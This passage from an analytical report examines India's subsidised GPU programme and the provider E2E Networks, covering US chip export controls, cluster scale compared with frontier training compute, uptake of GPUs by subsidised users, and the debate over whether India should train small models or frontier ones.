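The rule's main exception is a particular problem for the sovereignty argument. In the five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips without the new licence if the supplier reports the transaction, but locally owned companies need the licence. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

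If the United States put India on the list on the same terms, Amazon could keep filling its data centres in Mumbai with chips while E2E waited for permission. The Indian ownership that helps protect E2E's customers from American warrants would then put E2E at a disadvantage in buying chips. The diffusion rule also favoured American and allied companies, giving them the broadest approvals.

Countries can also negotiate better access. A US rule that took effect in July 2026 lets the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence, in line with an AI agreement between the two countries (Federal Register, 2026). India is a large market and a useful partner against China, so it could reasonably seek similar terms. But the UAE's access came from a bilateral deal that a later US government could reopen.

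A cut-off would also take effect more slowly than Microsoft's suspension of Nayara, giving India more time to negotiate or find other suppliers. The GPUs already in Chennai and Delhi would keep running, and Dua expects at least six years of use from each generation. E2E would lose its growth first, because he expects most of it to come from new capacity. Over several years, Indian users would fall behind those who could still buy the latest chips.

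### Other suppliers and Indian chips

Buying from AMD or Google would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia and might get it better prices. India would still depend on US export policy, because the same controls cover AMD's and Google's advanced chips.

Those controls may also cover chips designed outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can apply to a chip made abroad with American technology, depending on the type of chip and where it is going. The November rule kept this provision's worldwide reach for advanced computing chips. A South Korean AI chip could therefore be subject to US law, although at present selling it to India wouldn't normally require a licence.

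China's Huawei makes the most developed alternative to US AI chips, the Ascend series. But in May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could breach US export rules, and India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Indian clouds that bought Ascend chips would depend on China instead of the United States, and might lose access to Nvidia's chips as well.

An Indian GPU is still some way off. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in early 2025 that India could have one in three to five years. Manufacturing it is a problem as well as designing it. India's most advanced large chip factory, which the Tata group is building at Dholera in Gujarat, is meant for 28-nanometre and older processes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a process several generations newer. A 28-nanometre factory can make useful chips for cars and appliances, but it can't make a competitive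 GPU for training large models.

Even with its own design, an Indian company would therefore probably have to use a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. US rules presume that an advanced logic chip made there is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November rule reduced the ways to show this for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, and the remaining options depend partly on where the designer is based.

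## Whether subsidised Indian GPUs can support frontier-scale models

India can buy Nvidia's chips without a US licence for now, but producing a frontier-scale model also requires putting enough of them on one network and paying to run them for months. E2E's figures show how far the subsidised programme is from doing that, and that its users have not needed all the GPUs they already have.

### E2E beside the largest clouds and clusters

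E2E took in Rs 380.5 crore, about $41 million, in the six months to September 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments from July to September. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

E2E paid $65 million to $70 million for its first B200 cluster. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had capital spending of $51.1 billion in the quarter, or about the price of E2E's cluster every three hours. This comparison is fairer than one between revenue and Amazon's total capital spending, which includes warehouses.

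The gap in computing power is smaller but still very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s at 16-bit speeds. E2E's largest known cluster, its 1,024 B200s, is equivalent to about 2,300 H100s, and its whole fleet to roughly 5,500. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, more than 600 times as many as E2E's largest known cluster.

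Epoch AI cautions in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that a data centre of that size may be running many jobs at once. Colossus 2 serves several companies. But a training run on a tenth of it would still have more than 60 times the computing power of E2E's cluster.

The whole IndiaAI list comes to about 50,000 H100 equivalents, assuming every listed chip exists. A single Google site in Nebraska had 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and one in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 by April 2026.

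### Why 45,081 GPUs are not one cluster

Even those 50,000 H100 equivalents couldn't work together on one model. In training, each group of GPUs processes its own batch of data and calculates corrections to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their corrections, update the model and start the next batch. They repeat this many thousands of times. In the standard method, no group can move on until the exchange is finished, so a slow connection anywhere delays all of them.

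For a model with 14 billion parameters, one set of corrections takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A link of 400 gigabits per second, typical for a single GPU in a modern Nvidia cluster, can carry that in about half a second. A 10-gigabit link between two data centres would take 22 seconds, leaving thousands of expensive GPUs idle.

The chips are also poorly matched. The 13 types on IndiaAI's list run at different speeds and need different software. Some, such as Nvidia's L4 and Amazon's Inferentia, are mainly for running trained models.

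Developers can train a model across several sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 both used multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But the companies behind those models could plan the sites, chips and links between them as one system, while IndiaAI would have to get the same result from 14 competing providers.

### What Gnani AI's allocation could train

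E2E agreed to supply Gnani AI's GPUs on a single InfiniBand fabric, according to siliconindia's *E2E Networks Bags Rs 177 Crore GPU Allocation Order*. An allocation on one network is more useful to a model builder than one split across several.

The total computation available is the number of GPUs, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the number of seconds. An H100 or H200 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. A share of 40% is reasonable for a well-run cluster, because GPUs lose time waiting for data and for each other. Over 360 days:

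1,504 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,104,000 = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Gnani's planned 14-billion-parameter voice model would need much less than that. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token of training data: two to process the token and four to work out the corrections. Assuming 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Gnani's GPUs could do that in about 16 days, and starting from Nvidia's speech models may shorten the job. The table compares both figures with Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, for three well-known models. Developers don't disclose the figures for the strongest models of 2026, so the last row is a rough outside estimate.

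| Training run or allocation | FLOP | Compared with Gnani's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, 10 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Gnani AI's 1,504 GPUs for 360 days | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 times |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 8 times |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 25 times |
| Strongest models of 2026 | more than 10²⁷ | more than 50 times |

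The larger of E2E's two IndiaAI orders could support a training run about the size of GPT-4's, more than three years after GPT-4 came out. Compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Yotta has the best chance of doing better. If a single customer had exclusive use of all 8,192 of its listed B200s, on one network, for 360 days, the chips could deliver about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the estimate for Grok-3.

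Cost is as much of an obstacle as cluster size. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 694 million H100-hours at the same 40% utilisation. At the programme's 12-month price of Rs 130 per GPU-hour, that would cost around Rs 9,000 crore, nearly nine-tenths of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

Indian builders need not be as far behind as these totals make them look, because training methods have improved. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024 that was competitive with leading closed models of the time. Gnani's allocation is 13 million GPU-hours, more than four times as many.

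But DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research and failed experiments, and such work uses most of a leading lab's research compute. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. An Indian company can skip some experiments by using published methods, but it will then usually lag behind the companies that ran them.

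### What Indian builders have produced

Sarvam, which has the strongest results so far, trained on Yotta's GPUs, not E2E's. It received 4,096 H100s, the largest single allocation at the time, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. In early 2026 it released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger model uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, and Sarvam said it was trained on 12 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok-3.

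Sarvam's GPU allocation could have supplied far more compute than the main training run of its 105-billion-parameter model used. Outlook Business put the cost of the allocation at Rs 246.71 crore, which at E2E's six-month H100 rate would pay for all 4,096 GPUs for about 180 days, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The main training run used about 3% of that. Experiments, the smaller model and later stages of training would have used some of the rest, but it is unclear how much of the allocation Sarvam used.

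E2E's own two customers have made less visible progress. Gnani previewed a voice model of 5 billion parameters in February 2026, well short of the planned 14 billion. E2E's work for Gnani started late, so its GPUs may have contributed little to the preview. Gan AI planned a speech model of 70 billion parameters. Its 1,024 H200s could train one on 10 trillion tokens in about four months, but it does not appear to have released a model of that size.

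BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by IIT Bombay, released a 17-billion-parameter model called Param2 in February 2026. Independent tests of these models are scarce. Sarvam published its own benchmark scores, mostly against open models of similar size. Those comparisons support the claim that an Indian team can train a competent mid-sized model from scratch, but they provide little evidence about frontier-scale models.

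### Whether builders lack GPUs

A shortage of GPUs does not seem to be holding these companies back, because they have not used all the GPUs they were given. On the April 2026 call, an analyst asked how E2E's utilisation could be 80% if it had promised almost all its Hoppers to IndiaAI. Dua replied that E2E had supplied the scale IndiaAI's users required but had "not insisted" that they take more, according to E2E's transcript. E2E sold the remaining capacity to other customers.

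The revenue figures support him. At full use, the Gan AI and Gnani AI orders would bring in about Rs 66 crore a quarter. In July, Dua said IndiaAI had contributed about a fifth of revenue in "the previous quarter". That would be about Rs 32 crore if he meant April to June, about half the full-use amount, or about Rs 20 crore if he meant January to March. Either figure may include smaller IndiaAI customers, so the two large orders could have brought in even less.

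The fall in IndiaAI's share of revenue also overstates the decline in its business with E2E. Dua said in April that all government work made up no more than 35 to 40% of January-to-March revenue, or at most Rs 38 crore. If the later figure is for April to June, government revenue may have fallen only slightly while other revenue grew quickly. International customers' share was 35 to 37% in the earlier quarter and barely changed in July's figures, so their spending grew roughly in line with total revenue.

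The whole programme has the same problem of low uptake. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in October, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

Price may not be the main reason some GPUs went unused. Outlook Business cited a report that the state covers 100% of computing costs for companies developing foundation models, and that the 40% subsidy is for other work. Its figures for Sarvam don't fit that account, because they show a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a cost of Rs 246.71 crore, which is 40%. But if Gnani and Gan AI do get their GPUs free, price doesn't explain why they left some unused. They may have been short of training data or engineers, or may have needed fewer GPUs than they asked for.

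There is, however, strong evidence of demand. In July, according to E2E Networks, Dua described use of the new B200s as "quite a maximal utilization" and said the existing fleet was busier than in any earlier quarter. E2E was also raising its prices, partly because its hardware costs had gone up.

Its largest contract, the Rs 1,000 crore term sheet, is also with an Indian customer. Business Standard's *E2E Networks rises after signing Rs 1,000 crore AI infrastructure term sheet* (2026) reports that it moves the Blackwell capacity E2E deployed in May from pay-as-you-go to a long-term commitment. If the contract covers only those 1,024 B200s, from the start of September until it ends in June 2029, the price is about Rs 390 per GPU-hour. That is four times what IndiaAI pays for an H200, for a chip a little over twice as fast, though the price includes other services. At least one Indian company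 apparently wants the newest chips enough to commit to nearly three years at that price.

Low uptake and full clusters can coexist. The official was talking about 14 suppliers and 13 kinds of chip, and builders may want Blackwells while older or less familiar chips sit idle. E2E can also fill its machines with customers from outside the programme. The evidence doesn't support a general shortage among subsidised users. They have more GPUs than they use, but none has a cluster large enough for a frontier run.

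### Exports and the five-year purchase

In response, the government plans to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time to anyone in the world at commercial rates, which the industry had requested. It also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest bidding round, for 10,000 GPUs, and hand it out to Indian applicants as they come forward.

The official who described the export plan said it would keep suppliers profitable until Indian demand picks up. E2E's accounts show why suppliers might need that help. In January to March 2026, government work brought in at most Rs 38 crore, less than the company's Rs 51.3 crore of depreciation, the accounting charge for wear and ageing. International customers added about Rs 34 crore, and E2E made a pre-tax profit of Rs 8.6 crore. Without foreign customers or others to replace them, it would have made a loss and had less money for the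 next cluster, which Indian builders could also use.

The less favourable reading is that the scheme is creating an industry that serves foreign builders instead of the Indian ones it was meant for. Commercial rates are higher than the programme's, so suppliers have a reason to prefer foreign customers, and long contracts can tie up the GPUs. In November, E2E received a three-year foreign order worth Rs 136 crore from a model developer, the kind of customer the Mission was meant to support in India. If Gnani decided next year that it needed more than its full allocation, some of that capacity would already be taken.

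For E2E, the first reading fits better so far. The foreign order is small. It would cover about 530 H200s at IndiaAI's price, and fewer at a commercial rate. A foreign customer paying a commercial rate doesn't receive the subsidy directly. This assessment would change if E2E started turning away Indian builders, or if most of its new GPUs went abroad.

Under the five-year purchase, the state takes on much of the loss that suppliers now bear when too few Indian users rent the GPUs. Business Standard put the average L1 price over the first three rounds at nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour. At that price, 10,000 GPUs for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, almost half the Mission's budget, though newer chips and longer terms could change the price a good deal.

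A guaranteed buyer should make it easier for suppliers to borrow and build, but it won't give model developers more data or engineers. By 2031 the state could be handing out time on chips that few developers want. A guaranteed buyer also doesn't solve the problem of scale. If the 10,000 GPUs were H100s, they would provide about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over all five years, less than the estimate for a single leading model of 2026.

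### The case for smaller models

Many people in Indian technology think the country shouldn't attempt a frontier model. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, argued in 2024 that India should leave giant models to Silicon Valley companies with the money to build them, and use those models to create smaller ones trained on Indian data for Indian uses. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made a similar argument at Davos in January 2026, saying that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could handle about 95% of the work.

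The arithmetic supports their position. A 14-billion-parameter model needs 16 days of Gnani's allocation, so the programme could support dozens of such projects at once. The compute for one frontier run could train more than a thousand such models. Scale also doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One suspected reason is that other companies had better algorithms. However, that comparison is from 2025, and training runs have kept growing.

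Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, replied to Nilekani in January 2025 that India needed both to train its own models and to build on other people's, and that neglecting the skill of training was a mistake. The strongest argument for this view is that small models owe much of their quality to large ones. Developers use a large model to generate training data for a small one, or they start from open weights that someone else spent heavily to produce. If foreign companies stopped publishing weights or restricted access, the supply of good small models would shrink too. A country that had never trained a large model would also have few people who knew how to respond.

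That is a good argument for keeping teams like Sarvam's in practice, and the present clusters are big enough for that, but it is a weaker argument for chasing the frontier with subsidised GPUs. If India trained a model with a fiftieth of the leading compute, it would preserve the skills but still need foreign models, and Sarvam's customers can already choose Chinese ones. To go further, India would need to concentrate its money on one or two very large clusters and a few builders, leaving less for most of the start-ups and universities that the programme now serves.
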